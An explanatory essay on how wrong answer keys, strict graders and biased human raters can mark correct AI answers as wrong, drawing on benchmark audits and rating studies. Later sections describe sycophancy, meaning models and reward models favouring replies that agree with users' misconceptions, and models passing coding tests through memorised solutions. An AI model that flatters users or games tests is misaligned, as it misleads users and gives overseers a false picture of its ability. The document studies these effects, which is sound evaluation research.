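# Can an AI be right when human labels say it is wrong? Evaluator bias and the limits of human judgement as ground truth

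## What it means for a model to be right when its label says it is wrong

People write the answers that an AI model learns to reproduce, rate its replies, and compile the tests that rank it against other models. Some of their judgements are wrong, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer. The problem grows as models improve, because graders find it harder to tell a strong model's mistakes from their own.

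Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions that experts wrote to test advanced models, contains a question about four distant stars. One observer sees the same angle between every pair of stars. Another observer, in a different frame of reference, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135 degrees to both. The question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θᵢⱼ is the angle the second observer sees between stars i and j. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2 − √2, about 0.59. The stored answer was −√2, about −1.41, and the grading software marked the model wrong on every attempt. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine rejected answers like this one. Their reviewer found that the stored answer came from correct algebra with a mistake in the final arithmetic.

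We can tell without any physics that the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) cannot be negative, because a cosine never exceeds 1. Its exact value follows from the fact in relativity that, for two rays of light separated by an angle θ, the product of their energies and (1 − cos θ) is the same for every observer. If we multiply that product for stars 1 and 4 by the one for stars 2 and 3, then divide by the products for stars 1 and 2 and for stars 3 and 4, the energies cancel. The result is 1 because the first observer sees equal angles. For the second observer, this gives (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 + √2/2) = 1 − cos θ₃₄, so the ratio is 1/(1 + √2/2), which equals 2 − √2.

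### Accuracy and agreement

A *label* is the verdict or answer attached to an example and used to train or grade a model. Here, the label was −√2. *Ground truth* is whatever developers treat as the correct answer when they train or grade a model, and despite its name, it may be wrong. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions for comparing models, and its *answer key* is the set of reference answers or tests used to grade their responses. A *rater* is a person who scores or compares a model's outputs.

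*Accuracy* is the share of a model's answers that are true, and *agreement* is the share that match the labels. A benchmark measures agreement, even when the published table calls it "accuracy". In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) criticize many benchmarks for conflating the two. They point out that treating human labels as ground truth assumes that the human is better than any model trained on those labels.

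A model's answer may be right or wrong, and so may the label, which gives four combinations.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | The two match, and the grader counts a success | The two differ, and the grader counts a correct answer as an error |
| Model wrong | The two differ, and the grader counts a real error | If the model repeats the label's mistake, the grader counts an error as a success; if it makes a different mistake, the grader counts an error, though by comparison with a false answer |

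Accuracy minus agreement therefore equals the share of questions where the model is right and the label wrong, minus the share where the model repeats the label's mistake. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, 10 of them with wrong labels, and two models each answer 88 of the 90 correctly labelled questions correctly. On the other ten, the first model gives seven correct answers, two that match the wrong label and one that is wrong in a different way. Its accuracy is 95% and its agreement 90%. The second model gives one correct answer and nine that match the wrong label, so its accuracy is 89% and its agreement 97%. The benchmark scores models by agreement, so it puts the less accurate model seven points ahead. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, gives both effects as reasons to distrust scores based on a flawed answer key, since models lose credit for valid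 answers that the key's writers did not expect and gain credit by matching the key's errors.

Errors in an answer key are harder to find when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for bad questions by inspecting every item on which at least one of several models disagreed with the key. They acknowledge that their count is a lower bound, since the method misses any faulty item on which all the models agree with the key.

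A mismatch can also arise when the label is correct. Ansari and colleagues sorted each rejected answer into one of three categories. A *model error* is a false answer to a sound question, a *grader error* is a correct answer that the software failed to match to an equivalent, correct key, and a *benchmark error* is a defect in the question or its reference answer. Defective questions complicate this classification because whether an answer is right can depend on whether one means the question as written or as intended. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the results page for a very difficult mathematics test, several models correctly solved a public problem as written, but an error in the statement made it different from the problem its author intended.

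### Questions of fact, convention and preference

Whether a model can be more correct than its labeller depends on what would make an answer correct at all.

The answer to a *question of fact* does not depend on who labels it. A proof is valid or it has a gap, and a later biopsy can confirm or refute a doctor's reading of a scan. Some labelling mistakes are obvious to anyone. Vendrow and colleagues cite a school arithmetic problem that begins "You had 14 bags" and ends by asking how many bags you have. The stored answer is 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag. On questions of fact, a model is "more correct than the labeller" in the ordinary sense when its answer is true and the label is false, even if the model is not cleverer than the labeller in general.

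A *question of convention* is about where people have drawn the line between categories. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into named classes, was long the standard test of image recognition. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by one model on ImageNet. One photograph showed an unbaked bagel, which the label called "dough" and the model called "bagel". No further fact about the object would settle which is right. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) discusses the separate classes "laptop" and "notebook", whose dictionary definitions overlap, and suggests either merging them or not penalising a model for swapping them. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found the same problem with "sunglass" and "sunglasses". On such questions, a model can be more correct than a labeller only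 in the limited sense of applying a stated rule more consistently, and if no rule covers the case, neither answer is more correct.

Classification tests depend on both convention and fact. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed an image labelled "bee" that the model had classed as "fly". The insect was a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly, so the model was right and the label wrong in the ordinary sense. In another image, the model classed a yellow car as a "taxi", though only its colour suggested it was one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of that city's taxis, found the same car model and licence plate design, and judged the answer correct.

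A *question of preference* asks what people want or value, and for such questions the meaning of "more correct" is in dispute. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who judge whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One answers yes and the other no, and each gives the same answer when asked again. They hold different standards, and neither has made a mistake. One might still say that a model is more correct than a rater if it predicts what the rater would conclude on reflection, or what most people would prefer. The appeal to reflection makes some sense, because people do reject their own earlier judgements. In one dataset that Chew and colleagues analyse, four annotators labelled sentence pairs with written reasons, and two months later reviewed the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. Some rejected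 their own. The majority's preference is a weaker basis for correcting a rater, since having unusual taste is not a mistake.

One decision may involve more than one kind of question. Yang (2026), in *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, imagines an AI system that plans public services for several districts, with a software-checked proof that no permitted plan costs less. Residents object that they would wait too long. They do not dispute the proof, which settles the question of cost. They object that the plan's requirements left out a limit on waiting times, and no proof can establish how long a wait they ought to accept.

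### What a label is

On one view, the label defines the task. If a company wants software to sort complaints the way its own staff do, the staff's verdicts are the whole specification, and a program that departs from them has failed, even if the staff are fallible. The view also has a good practical argument in its favour. An answer key that everyone accepts in advance makes scores comparable, whereas one that developers may contest whenever their model disagrees with it gives them an excuse for every failure. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) set out what this view assumes in active learning, a technique in which software picks the examples most worth sending to a human. It assumes that each example has a single true label and that the human supplies it without noise. They think both assumptions often fail in work on language.

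On the other view the label is evidence about the truth, and a disagreement between model and label is a question to settle. Chew and colleagues take this position from survey research, where statisticians have long treated an answer as a measurement. A person who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours in one interview and four in the next. In the same way, they write the label that annotator *i* gives to example *j* on occasion *t* as

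Y = μ + ε,

where μ is the true label of the example and ε is the error. For questions on which people hold different standards, they let μ vary from one annotator to another.

The drawback of this second view is that somebody has to settle whether the model was right, and that verdict is another human judgement. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, two reviewers independently examined 196 rejected answers. They assigned 56 of them to different categories, and a third review had to decide. In 34 of these, they disagreed only over whether to blame the grader or the benchmark, and neither verdict counts against the model. In the other 22, only one reviewer blamed the model.

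The two views differ over whether anything besides the labeller's verdict could show that verdict to be wrong. For the star question, algebra could, so it would be unreasonable to call −√2 correct just because the answer key contains it. For "laptop" against "notebook", there is only the rule book, so the label can reasonably be taken to define the task. Chew and colleagues propose a statistical test for cases in between. If annotators disagree mostly on particular examples, a single shared truth is plausible and those examples are just hard. If the disagreement comes mostly from particular annotators, or pairs of annotators who regularly endorse each other's reasoning, separate truths fit better. The test helps, but it does not fully avoid the circular reasoning that Gruber and colleagues describe, in which researchers take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective and then cite its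 subjectivity to explain the disagreement.

### Where human judgement enters

In supervised learning, people label examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs reproduce the labels. The way people gather labels affects what the labels can express. ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of a given class and then asked annotators whether that class was present. A photograph of a cluttered desk could therefore carry only the label "monitor", and a model that answered "mouse" would count as wrong even though a mouse was in view.

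Developers use human ratings later, when they turn a language model into an assistant. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Raters see two or more replies to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which replies raters will favour. They then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. No step requires anyone to establish that a reply is true. The method rewards true statements if raters reliably notice false ones, but it rewards confident falsehoods if raters prefer them to hesitant truths.

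Benchmarks are the third place where evaluator bias can enter. An answer key for physics or arithmetic can be checked, but in other subjects developers have little besides opinion to grade against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with experienced researchers' preferences as the ground truth. It estimates that other researchers match these labels 77% of the time; the best model tested matched 60%. The gap suggests that the model judges research less well than the researchers do, but its score would also fall wherever it correctly preferred the proposal they ranked lower, and only carrying out the proposals could show how often that happens. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that pairs of nearly equal replies may be good enough for training but are poor for grading, because noise averages out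 over a large training set, while each arbitrary label in a benchmark affects how the models are ranked.

Label errors matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the disagreements between model and label. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, the model's errors are independent of the label errors, and we set aside questions where both are wrong. If the model errs on 30% of questions, the label is wrong in about one in nine disagreements. If the model errs on 1%, the label is wrong in about five in six.

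The judge's task also becomes harder. Of the 676 apparent mistakes that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed, 221 were answers that no earlier model had given, so no earlier reviewer had judged them. The team used a panel of five instead of crowd workers, who often cannot assess such cases. More than once, a single panellist noticed evidence that changed the outcome. The team removed 298 of the 676, about 44%, from the list of mistakes, either because the model was right or because the image or its label was too doubtful to count. A panel can do this for photographs of insects and taxis, but it is less clear who could do it for an argument that no available judge can follow. Researchers have proposed several remedies, including debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

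### Random and systematic error

The harm done by wrong labels depends on their pattern as well as their number. A *random error* is independent of the question's content and of other labellers' mistakes. In an example from Chew and colleagues, an annotator correctly marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true, but the next time marks it as false because they are tired or distracted. A *systematic error* recurs on the same kind of question, so labellers share it and a model can learn it. In another of their examples, an annotator without medical knowledge twice marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false. If everyone a company hires lacks that knowledge, they will all make the same mistake.

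Adding labellers reduces only random error. If three people each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If all three get the same 10% wrong, the majority vote is also wrong on 10%, and their agreement makes those wrong labels look reliable.

Real labels contain both kinds of error. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 sentence pairs, each labelled by four annotators, and found that departures from the consensus varied far more between items than between annotators or rounds. The odds of a departure were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. That figure is inflated because the researchers identified ambiguity partly from the annotations themselves, but the errors were clearly not spread evenly across items.

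The error in the star question's key looks random, a slip that its author would probably not repeat. Another question in the same physics audit asks whether a particle on a spring can return to its resting point sooner with friction below the critical level than with critical friction. The key's answer is no and the model's was yes. The model was right because a lightly damped particle released from rest swings through the resting point in a finite time, while a critically damped one approaches it but never reaches it. Critical damping is the fastest way to settle without overshooting, and the reviewer suspected that the question's author had that condition in mind but left it out. Anyone who remembers the rule without the condition will label every such question wrongly, and a model trained on those labels will learn the same incomplete rule.

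## How answer keys and tests reject correct answers

A correct response can fail because the stored answer is wrong, the question has more than one reading, or the grading software does not recognise an equivalent answer. In coding, the tests may also require something that is not in the question.

### How each fault works

Humanity's Last Exam had a wrong reference answer to a question about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A small, fast model drafts the text, and the main model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the main model would accept the draft if the same model did both jobs. The reference answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. *HLE-Verified* points out that the question is about the algorithm, not the chips. The algorithm accepts a piece of text with probability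 min(1, P_target/P_draft), where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities that the main model and the drafting model give it. These are equal for identical models, so the rate is exactly 1.

Copying errors can also make an answer key wrong. ThaiExam, a collection of Thai school and professional exam questions, has an item that asks how many nouns a passage contains. The correct answer, seven, is not among the options. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, think text-recognition software misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking numeral for three.

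An answer key may be correct on only one reading of an ambiguous question. One problem in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, is to find the lowest energy of a small honeycomb of interacting quantum spins with an interaction strength of 1. The wording leaves unclear whether that strength multiplies the spins themselves or the Pauli matrices, a standard notation in which each quantity is twice as large. Every interaction involves two spins, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. A solver who uses a different convention from the key can do all the physics correctly and still be marked wrong. Ansari and colleagues fixed the question by writing out the formula.

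Overly strict matching led to a correct answer being rejected in PHYBench, another physics benchmark. In one problem, three identical balls sit on a smooth table with a rope around them and a fourth rests on top. The task is to find the tension in the rope if each ball has weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6) and the key was √6P/18. These are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 shows, but the grading software compared the form of the two expressions and gave no credit. Strict matching can also reject correct answers to simple arithmetic problems. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is to find the total cost of some popsicles and ice cream bars. Truong and colleagues found that the grader accepted $7 and rejected $7.00, even though the problem gives prices to the cent. The same grader treated the last number in a response as the answer, even when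 the model had ended by repeating a figure from the question.

Tests that require unstated details are a problem mainly in coding. SWE-bench gives a model a problem that users reported in a public software project, along with the code from before programmers fixed it. The model writes its own fix, which must pass hidden tests that usually come from the programmers' fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wants pylint's diagrams to show type hints, the notes in a program that give the type of each variable. The original fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the problem description never mentions it. A model that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check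 what its code does.

In a second task, from the mathematics library sympy, the description covers one fault in a function, but the tests come from a fix for three. Models often corrected the described fault and failed the tests for the other two.

### Audits of coding benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the solution, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, the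 tests were too wide because they checked for functions that the problem description left out, as in the sympy task. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble solving. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the full benchmark. The true share may be higher because the engineers did not re-examine 362 of the benchmark's problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or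 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so their rough agreement is little evidence about the other 445.

The tests rejected correct answers because of their original purpose, not because the benchmark's makers were careless. They came from working software projects, where programmers write tests to check one particular change, often after long discussion with colleagues. They were not meant to judge every possible solution from someone who had only read a description of the problem.

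### Audits of expert knowledge and language

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using outside experts and a software agent that searches the literature. About 29% of the answers conflicted with published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The literature supported about half, and for about 20% the verdict depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*).

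The exam's makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. They said the rate would have been 25% if a single dissenting expert had been enough to count against a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between FutureHouse's figure and theirs may therefore come from how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

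*HLE-Verified* reviewed all 2,500 questions in the exam. Its team, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the revised questions had wrong answer keys, since some revisions changed only the written solution, which graders ignore. Models typically scored seven to ten points higher on the corrected exam. On questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer, they scored 30 to 40 points higher, and GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%.

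Ansari and colleagues reviewed 250 physics questions from four benchmarks that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They blamed the question or its answer key for 143 of the failures, the grading software for 95, and the model for 12.

Label errors are also common in language datasets that were not designed to be especially hard. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) examined 160 examples from each of four datasets that test whether one text is faithful to another. In one example, the source passage calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to be judged is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was wrongly "inconsistent". The researchers found wrong labels in 6.2% of the paraphrasing examples, 8.1% of the fact-checking examples, 16.9% of the summaries and 21.2% of the dialogue examples. Because the samples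 were small, they also estimated minimum error rates for the full datasets, which ranged from 3.0% to 15.8%.

### What wrong labels do to rankings

Label errors would not change the ranking of models if they lowered every model's score by the same amount. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the first large study of errors in test labels, found that the ranking stayed the same, with a qualification. It examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio and estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about 6% for ImageNet and about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

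Correcting the labels did not change the overall order of models on ImageNet. On the mislabelled images alone, however, larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and matched the corrected labels less often, because they had learned more of the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if mislabelled images became 6% more prevalent in the test, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

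The networks in that study were trained on the same kind of labels they were tested against. Most language models today are not, and for them the effect can go the other way. Nahum and colleagues ranked nine models on the original labels and again on the corrected ones. DeBERTa-v3, a small model they had trained on other examples from the same four datasets, fell from second place to eighth. GPT-4, which had no such training, rose from third to first. A flawed key thus seems to raise the rank of models that learned from the same labellers and lower the rank of models that learned the task elsewhere, though nine models is a small sample.

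Grading software can distort a ranking even when the answer key is correct. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place once Truong and colleagues accounted for invalid questions. Formatting probably caused much of this change. They had found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100, and 28 of these were due to the grader.

### Why wrong keys gather among a strong model's failures

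We can now calculate how fast the share of recorded failures caused by wrong keys grows as a model improves. Let *w* be the share of questions with wrong keys and *a* the model's accuracy. We assume that every question has one right answer and that the model's mistakes are independent of the key's. We also assume that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer, as they must on a yes-or-no question, so the grader marks the model correct.

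The grader then records a failure in two situations. Either the model is right and the key wrong, which happens on a share *wa* of questions, or the model is wrong and the key right, which happens on (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*). The share of failures that the key causes is

*wa* / [*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)].

If 3% of the answer keys are wrong and the model is 90% accurate, about 22% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct (0.027/(0.027 + 0.097)). At 99% accuracy, the share is about 75%.

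| Model's accuracy | Failures due to the key, if 3% of keys are wrong | Failures due to the key, if 10% of keys are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7% | 21% |
| 90% | 22% | 50% |
| 97% | 50% | 78% |
| 99% | 75% | 92% |

The key causes half of the failures when the model is wrong exactly as often as the key is.

If the model's wrong answer always differed from the key's wrong answer, the 22% would fall only to 21%. The assumption that the model's errors are independent of the key's errors matters more. If questions with wrong keys are also harder, so that the model gets only half of them right while its overall accuracy stays at 90%, wrong keys cause 15% of the failures.

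The same arithmetic applies when a benchmark's makers choose questions by testing them on models. According to Ríos, Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if leading models failed it. This screen removes sound questions that the models can answer, but it lets through nearly every question with a wrong key, because a model would match the key only by making the same mistake as the question's writer. Suppose that 10% of submitted questions had wrong keys and that the models could answer half of the rest. Of every 100 submissions, 10 with wrong keys and 45 with right ones would get through, so 18% of the finished exam would have wrong keys. Human review could have removed questions with wrong keys, but The Decoder notes that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check it fully.

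Audits that look only at a model's failures select in the same way, which is why they find such high error rates. OpenAI's 59.4% does not apply to all of SWE-bench Verified, and the physics audit does not show that 95% of physics questions have a faulty key or grader.

### Using models to find wrong labels

Wrong answer keys are concentrated among the questions that strong models fail, so those failures are a good place to look for them. Nahum and colleagues had four language models label every example under several instructions, then averaged their probabilities. When the combined verdict disagreed with the original label, it was right more often the more confident it was. Above 95% confidence, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels turned out to be human errors.

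Truong and colleagues used a method that needs only a record of which models passed which questions. It begins with the usual practice of describing a model by its average score. If that score captures everything the results can reveal about a model's ability, the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly must have the form

p = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the difficulty of the question, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Specialists in educational testing call this the Rasch model. Under it, an abler model is more likely to succeed on every question, so success on one question cannot be negatively correlated with success on another. A question that weak models tend to pass and strong models tend to fail breaks this rule, and the researchers send it to an expert.

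They flagged 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks this way. On the benchmark where the method worked best, reviewers confirmed faults in 84% of the flagged questions. The method also exposed 16 bad questions in GSM8K that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. It can raise false alarms on a benchmark that tests two unrelated skills, because a model may be strong in one and weak in the other. It also works less well when the models are similar, so Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

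Finding a bad label is easier than fixing it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) re-examined part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Its annotators labelled each faulty question with the type of error, but correcting the errors automatically was still difficult.

### Faults that credit wrong answers

Flawed grading can also raise a model's score. AIR-Bench, an AI safety benchmark, includes a prompt in heavy slang that asks for a graphic novel character who is a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models are marked down for writing the stereotype. Truong and colleagues found that models scored higher if they missed the slang and wrote about actual birds.

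In coding, the corresponding fault is a test that checks too little. SWE-Bench Pro's engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier project, UTBoost, added tests to the original SWE-bench and exposed incorrect fixes that the benchmark had accepted.

The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, but OpenAI estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. On that estimate, a model that passed every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of these points may be deserved, since a model can solve a badly specified task by guessing what its author wanted.

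Contamination can have the same effect. A model is contaminated if its training data included the benchmark's questions or answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test for this by questioning three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the task description. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

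Unfair tests can reward contamination, where a model has seen the benchmark's solutions in training. If a test requires a name that appears only in the original fix, a model that memorised the fix can pass while one that solved the problem itself fails. Auditing a model's failures may therefore not be enough to establish its accuracy, because it may have passed other tests through memorisation.

### How auditors decided who was right

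Auditors differ in what they count as proof. Anyone can check the rope tension with a line of algebra, and an engineer can run a program to see what it does. A formal proof, which software can verify step by step, would be stricter, but few benchmark questions come with one. FutureHouse relied on published papers, which may disagree or be out of date. Truong and colleagues had two licensed medical professionals check the medical questions and a native speaker check the Thai ones, but they checked many factual questions against public sources such as Wikipedia.

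What reviewers see before they decide can also sway their judgement. Nahum and colleagues took the most care over this. Two of them judged the disputed examples independently, in shuffled order, without seeing the original label or the models' verdict. They agreed on 76% of the examples at first and 93% after discussion. OpenAI's engineers formed their own opinion of each SWE-Bench Pro task before they read the automatic analysis. Northcutt and colleagues showed each suspect image to five crowd workers, along with the original label and the algorithm's alternative. They overturned the label if fewer than three workers supported it, but admit that even a unanimous panel was sometimes wrong.

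*HLE-Verified* had several models attempt each question eight times, and the team's experts weighed the results alongside the verdicts of outside specialists. This risks circularity, because the experts will be more suspicious of a key that differs from the models' usual answers. Alibaba also makes some of the models that the exam ranks, but there is no sign that it favoured them. Its Qwen3-Max gained 8 points on the corrected exam, and the other companies' models gained between 8 and 12.

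Most of these audits share a bias that careful reviewing cannot remove. Nahum and colleagues sent a label for expert review only if the models had disagreed with it, so their corrections could only move labels towards the models' combined answer. In the physics audit, reviewers removed 86 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 86 on every attempt. Its score rose from 47% to 79%, about what removing 86 failures would produce by arithmetic alone. The reviewers had good reasons for the removals, but they did not look for equally bad questions that the model had passed. A fairer design would also review a random sample of successes, or use statistical methods that estimate accuracy without a correct key.

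Even with this bias in the models' favour, auditors often sided with the label. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, the original label was right in slightly more than half of the disputes. Crowd workers upheld about half of the labels that Northcutt and colleagues' algorithm had flagged, and OpenAI's engineers found no serious fault in about 40% of the tasks that o3 had struggled with. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up fifteen older benchmarks in early 2025 and, on most of them, traced more than half of the models' failures to bad questions or labels. Some of the remaining failures were on very easy questions. In one, stirring coffee with a pen is a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and most of the models failed to work out that "it" was the coffee.

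Stronger models still make mistakes of this kind on harder material. One physics question asks for the sum of three numbers known as symmetry factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found them to be 48, 16 and 128, but then added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead of the numbers themselves.

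## Why human raters misjudge answers

People who rate AI answers rarely have an answer key. They compare two replies by reading them, recalling what they know about the subject, perhaps checking a claim or two, and then choosing one. They can make mistakes at each step, and many of these mistakes are systematic because the same features of an answer mislead most raters.

### Reading the answers

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured how much raters read by blurring the text on the screen and having them uncover it with the mouse. The 300 crowdworkers each earned $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. They skipped more words towards the end of a reply, especially in the one they rejected, so they had often made up their minds partway through. They went back to the reply they chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%, apparently more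 to confirm a decision than to test it.

A user asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One reply suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other digressed into uses of mayonnaise, including as a weapon. The recording of one rater's mouse movements shows the rater lingering on the remark about the weapon, and that rater chose the mayonnaise reply as more helpful.

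Raters who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as raters who disagreed (58% and 57%). Skipping text may still lead to wrong judgements, since two people who both miss an error in the last paragraph will also agree.

Long texts make the problem worse. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a team that spent almost £800 on crowdworkers, after screening them, running several pilots and offering a bonus for passing an attention check. The check was meant to be simple and easy to see, but only 24% of the crowdworkers passed it, while two language models did.

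### Missing knowledge

A rater who reads everything may still not know enough to judge it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Local students who had expertise in English but spoke it as a second language were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for native-speaking crowdworkers who said they had expertise in English and 69.0% for those who said they had none. The crowdworkers' claims of expertise therefore did not help identify the better raters. The paper suggests that the recruitment site may not have made clear that "expertise" meant knowledge of linguistics.

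A qualifying test does not guarantee good work either. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers passed such a test and then marked errors in texts that software had generated from data. The researchers re-examined 108 of these marks and considered 45.3% correct, about the same share as for language models given the same task.

Raters' ignorance matters most when a false answer is persuasive. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote requests in which a user states one and asks for comment. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, compared a reply that corrected the user and explained why with a reply that agreed. Each agreeing reply was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 versions. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions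 that the AI model Claude 2 had rated more likely to be true. Flattery is unlikely to explain their choices, because they had not stated the misconceptions themselves. They could not always tell a good explanation from a convincing false one.

### Prior belief

Flattery may play a part when raters judge replies to views they share. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and Sharma and colleagues looked for its origins in hh-rlhf, a public collection of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. The researchers then fitted the model

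P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ),

where φᵢ is +1, 0 or −1 depending on how A compares with B on feature *i*, αᵢ is the weight of that feature, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

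Preferring the more agreeable reply is sometimes correct, because a good reply agrees with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how valid the user's claim was and how strongly each reply endorsed it. The study covered three collections: hh-rlhf; Chatbot Arena, which contains votes from people who use a public website to compare models; and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

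| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, raters favoured agreement more when the user was right than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal question, so much of the pattern that Sharma and colleagues found may be reasonable. The Chatbot Arena results are more worrying, because voters there favoured agreement most when the user needed correcting. Those voters were real users choosing the reply they liked, whereas the hh-rlhf raters judged as if they had written the request. The bias therefore depends on who the raters are and what developers ask them to do.

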